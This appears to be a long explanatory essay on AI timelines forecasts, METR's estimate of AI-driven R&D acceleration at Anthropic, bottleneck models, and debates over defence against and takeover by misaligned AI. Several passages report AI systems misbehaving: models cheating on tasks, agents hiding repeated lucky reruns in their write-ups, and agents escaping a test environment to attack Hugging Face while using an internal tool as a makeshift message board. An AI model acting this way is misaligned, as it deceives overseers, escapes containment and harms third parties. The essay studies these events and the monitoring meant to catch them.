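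The authors said these improvements changed their views more than any new evidence about AI had. This supports the critics' general complaint about extrapolation, since adding limits to the model moved its date by years. But the date remained fairly near even under deliberately conservative assumptions. The simplified version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses such assumptions, and it gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research.

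Newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their predicted date for doomsday, often comparing their earlier most likely year with a newer median. AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that this exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. It had moved much further between 2018 and late 2022, from about 2070 to 2027.

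In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then moved their medians for coding automation about a year and a half earlier. New models had stayed on the fast trend, and METR's revised measurements made that trend look even faster. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought necessary for coding automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In December he had thought a slowdown within a year or two more likely than not, reasoning that companies couldn't keep expanding one kind of training so quickly.

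By August the team had supplemented time horizons with extrapolations of AI companies' revenue and of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a person's or team's work (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

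This method is less sensitive to its starting point than one might expect. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people enthusiastic about AI tools were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would delay Kokotajlo's date by about two years. An internal Anthropic survey found an average uplift of 4, which would bring the date forward by eight months.

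The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians moved.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first row is for a superhuman coder. The others are for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The August dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

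Kokotajlo found it reassuring that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. All three rely on guesses by the same few people, who acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The ranges are also very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding automation would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

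### The scenario's predictions so far

AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario by estimating how fast events are moving compared with the story. If something takes 18 months in reality and 12 in the story, its pace is 67%. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. By August, the group's estimate was 70% to 90%.

Some of AI 2027's technical and commercial predictions for 2025 were roughly right. It predicted that the leading company would reach $18 billion in annualised revenue, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also correctly predicted that coding agents would become useful sooner than AI personal assistants. But it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The uplift from AI was also lower than predicted, mainly because AI 2027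 had overestimated its starting level.

Progress on time horizons ran at 104% of the pace of the model's central path for a 2027 arrival, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the faulty public graph. The scenario's overall grade was 65%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but nearly half of them were about computing power, so the authors chose a method that gave it less weight.

The political predictions are harder to convert into a pace. In the scenario, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes acquiring computing power a priority. In August the authors said that this did not seem to have happened. They also thought OpenAI and Anthropic had probably not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario, because their defences did not yet hold against current AI agents. They still considered their estimates of China's share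 of computing power and of its lag behind American models roughly right.

The gap between American companies was also smaller than AI 2027 projected. The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in February the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. This could matter a great deal to the story, because a company with a smaller lead can't slow down for as long before a rival overtakes it.

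AI 2027's largest error, by its authors' own account, was predicting that the public would care more about AI than they later measured. Critics usually complain that scenarios leave out people's reactions, but this one predicted too strong a reaction by that measure. The authors still thought AI had become much more prominent over the year and wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI analysed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. The median forecast was almost exact for RE-Bench and for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% against an actual 40.7%). It was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low for Cybench, a hacking test. Some people who underestimated Cybench hadn't extrapolated its past scores. The group expected AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion,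 but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### What one or two years can test

Over one year, extending trends predicted test scores fairly well and people's responses to AI less well. Even 65% of the projected pace is a much better result than titotal's widest range of curves would have suggested. But the pace helps predict later events only if reality is following the same path as the scenario. If it isn't, those events may never happen, rather than just happening late.

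In the survey, people who expected AI to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Both groups could foresee the next year's test scores, but they disagreed about what those scores would lead to. Accurate predictions for 2025 are therefore weak evidence for the superintelligence that AI 2027 describes arriving two years later.

The most useful measurement, METR's time horizon, is also reaching the limit of what its tasks can measure. The model's central path for a 2027 arrival reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, far beyond the 16 hours that the tasks can reliably measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted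 as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't regard any of the figures as robust. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had worried that horizons would become too long to measure, because then it could be impossible to tell whether they were shooting towards infinity or still growing at a steady pace.

The scenario's ending depends on events that haven't had time to happen. AI would have to go from automating code to superintelligence in about a year, acquire goals that conflict with people's, hide them and then gain enough power to act on them. Critics especially dispute the last step. AI 2027 gave only about a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals in its story. In December 2025 Lifland put the chance of superintelligence within a year of full coding automation at 30%, and within three years at 60%. Most of that uncertainty would remain even if we knew exactly when coding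 automation will arrive.

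## Will bottlenecks slow AI, or will AI speed up its own development?

Whether AI could go from automating code to superintelligence as fast as AI 2027 describes depends on two opposing kinds of feedback. Better AI can speed up AI research, which then produces better AI. But research also needs computing power, electricity, data and time. Any of these can become a bottleneck, an input that can't grow as fast as the others and so limits the whole process.

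### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and the whole is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so the project could never be more than ten times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the overall speed-up is

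1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The ceiling is very sensitive to the last few per cent of the work. If AI could speed up 99% of the work instead of 90%, the maximum overall speedup would be 100-fold instead of 10-fold, and forecasters rarely know the share that precisely.

The ceiling can also rise. In the example, the slow tenth of the work now takes up more than half of the project's time, so researchers have a much stronger reason to shorten it. If they double its speed, the project takes 14 days. Even a tenfold ceiling would be little comfort to someone worried about losing control of AI, since it still allows a decade of research in one year.

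Computing power is the bottleneck that forecasters discuss most. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a company with ten times as many ideas and the same number of chips just has a longer queue of experiments. More chips require new factories and power supplies, which take years to build. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) identifies power and chips as the tightest constraints, but estimates that a training run in 2030 could still be about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

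Data runs short in some fields sooner than in others. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate new training data because a computer can check the answers. Checking a business strategy or a treatment for back pain takes longer.

Some experiments also take a fixed amount of time. If a training run lasts three months, a brilliant researcher has to wait as long for the result as a mediocre one. Researchers can try ideas on small models first, but what works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

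### The research loop

The simplest model of AI speeding up its own development includes only software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much a company gets out of its chips. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, meaning all the research done so far. As the easy ideas run out, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last.

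Now suppose AI does all the research. When software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much research from twice as many researchers, so it takes 11% less time. If the first doubling takes 6 months, infinitely many doublings fit into about 55 months. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, and progress slows down although AI is doing all the work.

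| Improvement in software | r = 1.2 (months) | r = 1 (months) | r = 0.8 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 32 times | 24 | 30 | 44 |
| About 1,000 times | 38 | 60 | 148 |
| About 1 million times | 50 | 120 | 983 |
| Infinite | 55 | Never | Never |

The first AI 2027 timelines model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the last. The research loop could cause such a curve, but it also makes the forecast depend on whether r is above or below 1.

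Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. It finds that software has probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. But companies also bought many more chips for experiments during those years, and some of the improvement came from the extra chips.

Estimates of r that leave out experimental computing can overstate how fast a loop that runs on software alone would go. Suppose software doubled twice while the number of researchers doubled once, which suggests that r is 2. If experimental computing also doubled twice, and researchers and computing matter equally, then research input doubled one and a half times, and each doubling of input gave 1.33 doublings of software. If AI now doubles the research workforce while the number of chips stays the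 same, input rises by only half a doubling. Software then improves by 0.67 of a doubling, which is too little to keep the loop going at the same speed.

The simple model also keeps r constant, although no amount of research can make software infinitely efficient. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden let r fall as software approaches a limit. Using inputs that were largely guesses, they estimated that such an explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

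Another omission is the time each loop takes, since a company has to train a new model before that model can do any research. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. After about four years in the example with r at 1.2, each doubling takes less than a month. If training a new model still took a month by then, growth could not keep following the curve in the table. It could still be faster than exponential, because each new model might be a bigger improvement than the last.

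Adding AI researchers may also make each one less productive. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the more agents and computing a company devotes to a problem, the more of their work is lost or repeated. Estimates of r based on historical data already include some of this waste, since human researchers duplicate work too. But they may understate it, because no company has ever hired people as fast as it could copy AI agents.

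### Models with both kinds of feedback

A model that combines the two kinds of feedback needs an assumption about how well one input can replace another. In the 100-day project, more AI can't replace the slow tenth at all. The Cobb–Douglas equation, a common alternative in economics, puts no limit on how far extra labour can speed up research. If researchers and computing matter equally, 100 times as much research labour gives 10 times as much research with the same chips, and 10,000 times as much labour gives 100 times. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure how far labour can replace computing. The two were good substitutes in one version of their analysis, but could hardly replace each other in another version, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models.

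GATE, a model of the whole economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, includes both feedback and limits on it. Spending on chips and software research increases the computing power available for AI, which lets AI do more kinds of work, and the extra output pays for more chips. But research gets harder, expanding quickly costs more, and the tasks people still do limit total output. With the model's default settings, economic growth still rises far above anything in history. The best plan in the model also involves investing trillions of dollars in AI immediately, far more than companies spent in 2025. Real investors may have been too cautious, but GATE also assumes that investors can foresee the returns and that regulators don't restrict them.

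The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti get a very different result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They model the economy as a chain of tasks with weak links, in which fast machines can't fully make up for slow people, and they base the speed of automation on American economic history. Growth accelerates in their model, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. The acceleration is slow partly because of the weak links and partly because they assume AI will spread through work much as earlier machines did. If AI learned to do the remaining tasks within a few years, the weak links would disappear much sooner.

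In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker applied similar reasoning to METR's trend. Time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates since 2019. They assume that computing power drives better algorithms as well as bigger models, so halving its growth rate would also halve the growth rate of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projections of its computing power, they found that some milestones would arrive years later than the trend implies, with a one-month horizon delayed by as much as seven years. Because their assumption rules out a feedback loop that runs on software alone, the result isn't evidence against one.

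Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek instead added more feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Progress can then accelerate even if it would slow down in each sector alone. For example, suppose r is 0.8 for software and 0.5 for chips, and AI does the research on both. The number of AI researchers depends on software and chips together, so the two values add up to 1.3, which is above the threshold. For this reason, growth can become explosive even if AI automates only part of the research.

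For chips, r has been much higher than 0.5. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled roughly twenty times. But a new chip takes years to get from the laboratory to a data centre, so a feedback loop that includes chips would be stronger and slower than one in software alone.

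### METR's measurement at Anthropic

These models had little data on how much AI was already speeding up AI research until November 2026, when METR published an unusually close study of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR accepted no payment for the work, though Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

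METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Its main measurement was an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

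Twice as many index points a year means twice the progress only if a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power a company uses to train its models. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, and attributed this to reasoning models. Those models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison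 period, so they are unlikely to explain all of the later speed-up, but another new training method could have had a similar effect.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The case for continued acceleration rests partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The public evidence is weaker, because the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump in early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in pace.

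In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, because they are only one of the inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the Anthropic assessment, estimates the uplift in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

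1. Capability grows through larger training runs and better software. If the two normally contribute equally and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If they matter equally and computing stays on trend, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
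3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it would now have to be around 10.

In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) had guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the overall pace of research and development. The two figures differ partly because the July guess leaves out Cotra's first step.

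Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 12 in informal polls in October, which fits Cotra's estimate well. But they answered by clicking emoji in a chat channel, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. METR (2026) cites an experiment from early 2025 in which people overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

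*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains that a fourfold uplift, taken literally, means AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood considered that very unlikely for the model Anthropic was using at the time.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings and showed that an uplift of 7 could account for most of the speed-up. Tadepalli's *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) then calculated that, in the same model, an uplift of 7 implies Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing for experiments, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that many people at Anthropic would agree.

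OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep using the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3 and overall progress 10% to 12% faster. The researchers were comparing the latest AI with a fairly recent model, so the gain over having no AI would be larger. But METR's comparison period also ends in late 2025, so the gain in dispute is close to the one OpenAI asked about. Tadepalli expects the true uplift at Anthropic to be somewhat higher than OpenAI's answers suggest.

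If the uplift was that small, something else has to explain the acceleration. Tadepalli suggests it was an increase in compute for experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not experimental compute, and a company whose researchers became more productive would want to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the growth of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

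Anthropic would be buying the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, so such spending could still be part of the feedback. But a loop that needs more and more chips would run into limits on money, factories and electricity much sooner than a loop in software alone.

### A forecast that was too slow

The AI Futures Project had spent 2025 adding limits to its timelines model, which moved its dates years later. In August 2026, even the model's fastest version, with Kokotajlo's estimates, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. The group calculated that METR's figures implied a speedup of about 1.7 from AI alone, if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the gain. That speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

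If METR is right, this model included the research loop but made it too weak, so its forecast wasn't alarming enough. Critics of extrapolation usually expect missing feedback to have the opposite effect. Other forecasters also underestimated the loop. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reported that AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which counts both chips and software, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it 8%. Progress hasn't tripled in speed, but METR's estimate puts Anthropic much closer to that than most of these forecasters expected by now.

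In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the group's forecasts five days after METR's report. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with AI at this level would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, had previously given even odds of reaching this level by the end of 2028. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027.

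They used several methods, some of which extend only one trend:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift for each point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
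| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on data or reports from the same company. The first method also treats a very uncertain estimate as correct. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to a speed-up of around 1.7 and 96% to one of around 1.2. If METR's findings were five times as likely in the first case as in the second, the probability of the first case should rise to about 17%. If they were twenty times as likely, it should rise to about 45%. The size of the revision should therefore depend on how much one trusts evidence that Anthropic redacted. The group's forecast moved later when it tried requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

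Tadepalli separately objects to the forecast about top human experts because METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack what it needs to become a great surgeon or diplomat, such as data that can be collected only in hospitals and embassies. Those who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly base their case on this step from AI research to other fields, and METR's report has no evidence about it.

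He also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest models have nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in public tests, even though its internal models had seemed weaker than theirs. If AI's help with research now determined which company leads, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This is some evidence against a feedback loop so strong that rivals can't catch the leader, but the gap between the companies' unreleased models may be wider than the gap in public tests.

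### Can the loop sustain itself?

Some people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any use of AI to improve AI, which is already common. Others mean a feedback loop strong enough to make growth superexponential, or one that runs without people. Because the term has such different meanings, METR (2026) avoids it in a July note on the economics of the subject and asks whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

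Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for early and accurate forecasts about solar power, thinks the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He argues that keeping up the pace of AI progress already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep it from slowing.

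Naam wrote this in September and gave the lack of visible acceleration as one of his reasons. METR's report weakens that reason, but a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose software used to double every 12 months, and AI then takes over all the research and cuts the next doubling to 6 months. If r is 0.8 and the number of chips stays the same, the following doublings take about 7, 8.5, 10 and 12 months. The company would make rapid progress for nearly three years and then return to its old pace. If r is 1.2, the company would keep getting faster. Measurements from the first year would look similar in both cases.

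A direct test of whether AI can do AI research without people had much less dramatic results than METR's report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI had AI agents try to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the paper on that method. Each received 3,000 hours on a powerful chip and had no internet access.

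Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy earlier work. After adjusting for speed and excluding gains that broke the rules, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and they hid or played this down in their write-ups.

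Two newer models didn't fully match the human paper, though they had probably read it during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, without ever mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. So it was hard to carry out a good idea as well as to have one.

This was one task, and Owen and Bye note that the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. The result is also compatible with METR's, because AI could make most of the work much faster and still fail when left alone. METR measured a company in which people choose the projects and check the results, while Epoch AI left the agents to do everything.

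The misleading write-ups create another bottleneck, because people have to check everything the agents report. If checking takes a tenth of the time that a project used to take, the project can't become more than ten times as fast, however quickly the agents work. A company could remove that limit by letting other AI systems do the checking, but it would then have to trust those systems' reports.

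## Would companies, governments and defenders respond in time?

Even if AI speeds up its own development as much as METR's report suggests, the outcome still depends on what everyone else does in the meantime. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) expects superhuman AI to arrive later than in the scenario, but he accepts the timeline for the sake of argument and disputes its ending, in which the leading AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In that ending, everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are today, although AI 2027 also predicts cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and air filters in our buildings by then.

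### Defenders with AI of their own

Buterin first considers a biological attack. Filters and ultraviolet light would slow an airborne disease, routine air sampling would reveal an unfamiliar virus early, and people who learned within hours that they were infected could stay at home. He guesses that cleaner air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, fast testing by a factor of 3 and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so this would be just about enough to stop even measles from spreading.

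The multiplied result holds only if the three effects don't overlap and nearly everyone is protected. If half of all transmission happens in places with the full set of measures and half in places with none, total transmission falls by only 47%, and measles would still spread easily.

Buterin doesn't expect people to win a war against an AI outright, but he thinks an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail. Kokotajlo agrees that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in AI 2027, though he still expects the AI to win.

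Buterin admits that he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. He argues that attackers will find plenty of software faults if only they have an AI that looks for them, but that developers who have one too can run it on every program before release until few serious faults are left. He supports this by extrapolating a falling trend in faults per thousand lines of code, based on a survey by an AI research tool. His better argument is that if a hundred million superintelligent copies can't write secure software for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

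GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, offers some evidence for both halves of this argument. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to give access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to people who defend software. That gives defenders a head start that lasts until someone less careful has a similar model.

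The leading AI might also persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin would like everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation, as a Taiwanese app already does with suspicious messages. He concedes that universal adoption would be very difficult on AI 2027's schedule, but suggests it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions.

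All of this requires that the leading AI does not already control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot disable everyone's defences at once, and cannot control what people read so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences.

### Who has the second-strongest AI?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, objects that power has become too concentrated by that point in the story. He imagines that during 2028 the leading companies merge with their rivals or drive them out of business. Misaligned AIs design almost all of the remarkable new technologies and can neglect the ones that would prevent a takeover. Nobody has a slightly weaker AI that is loyal to people, and even if somebody did, he thinks a six-month lag would probably be too long. A country with an unhackable power grid would still have to face an army of robots.

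Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader during the intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project estimates that the gap was that small in February 2026, though faster AI research could widen it. But at least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and Kokotajlo expects the extra work of alignment to delay a company by more than three months.

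Having several leading companies helps less if they all make the same mistake. The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the same discussion that companies train their systems with similar methods and data. If four companies each had an independent 30% chance of aligning their AI, there would be a 76% chance that at least one succeeded. If they always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 30%.

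Tom Davidson, who also models how AI speeds up research, thought a six-month lag mattered much less. Physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, and he expects an AI takeover to take years too, so defenders who start a little late could still be ready. His argument is good if the attacker also needs a lot of factories and robots. But an attacker may have much less to build, because it needs only one weakness while defenders have to check for all of them. In that case, slow construction hurts the defenders more.

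Davidson also doubted that a misaligned AI could neglect defences without anyone noticing. A company's staff could ask it for the 50 best ideas for defence and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo answered that staff would struggle to agree whether an omission was sinister or just a difference of opinion. He conceded that the AI would have a harder time if the whole company distrusted it. In his story, though, the leaders trust it and worry about China and their competitors.

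Several misaligned AIs might still turn against one another. Davidson argued that one of them could offer to expose the others in return for a share of the future, and that people could use the law to make their promise credible. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, supported trying such deals but doubted that people would offer enough. He thought the AIs would have good reason to overthrow humanity together and share the gains.

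Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether somebody will have an aligned AI nearly as capable as the most dangerous one, and be free to use it. Buterin's defences are plausible if somebody does, but otherwise new technology would mostly help the misaligned AIs. Buterin therefore wants AI capabilities to spread and regards a race to build one dominant AI as dangerous. Kokotajlo also worries about a single dominant AI, but would rather have governments control the most powerful systems through an international agreement.

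Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027. In it, Buterin would have to specify who builds the defences, when they start and why the leading AI fails to stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, posted a more general objection before reading Buterin's essay. He asked why, before chatbots were found to encourage delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. Even after COVID-19, he noted, the world did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. The Y2K repairs are a good counterexample, but that problem had a fixed date, and firms that ignored it would have suffered from their own broken computers. The danger from AI may have no known date, and the owner of an office block has little reason to buy air filters against an attack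 that has never happened.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, people had to respond to a real break-in by AI agents. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when two of its agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* dates the hacking to 9–13 July.

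| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents attacked Hugging Face | 7 |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains enforcement powers over advanced AI models | 20 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has slowed its work | 36 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | 46 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 52 |
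| 14 October | The press reports the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | 93 |
| 4 December | The press reports that formal investigations are near | 144 |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI asked it to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it already had, and only then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. An earlier sign was that the agents had turned an internal software tool into a makeshift message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

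OpenAI made expensive changes once it knew about the problem. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer and isolated its test environments more strictly. It also extended monitoring of its more capable models to all reinforcement learning and to tests that involve tools. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this works, the response time will fall from a week to about an hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

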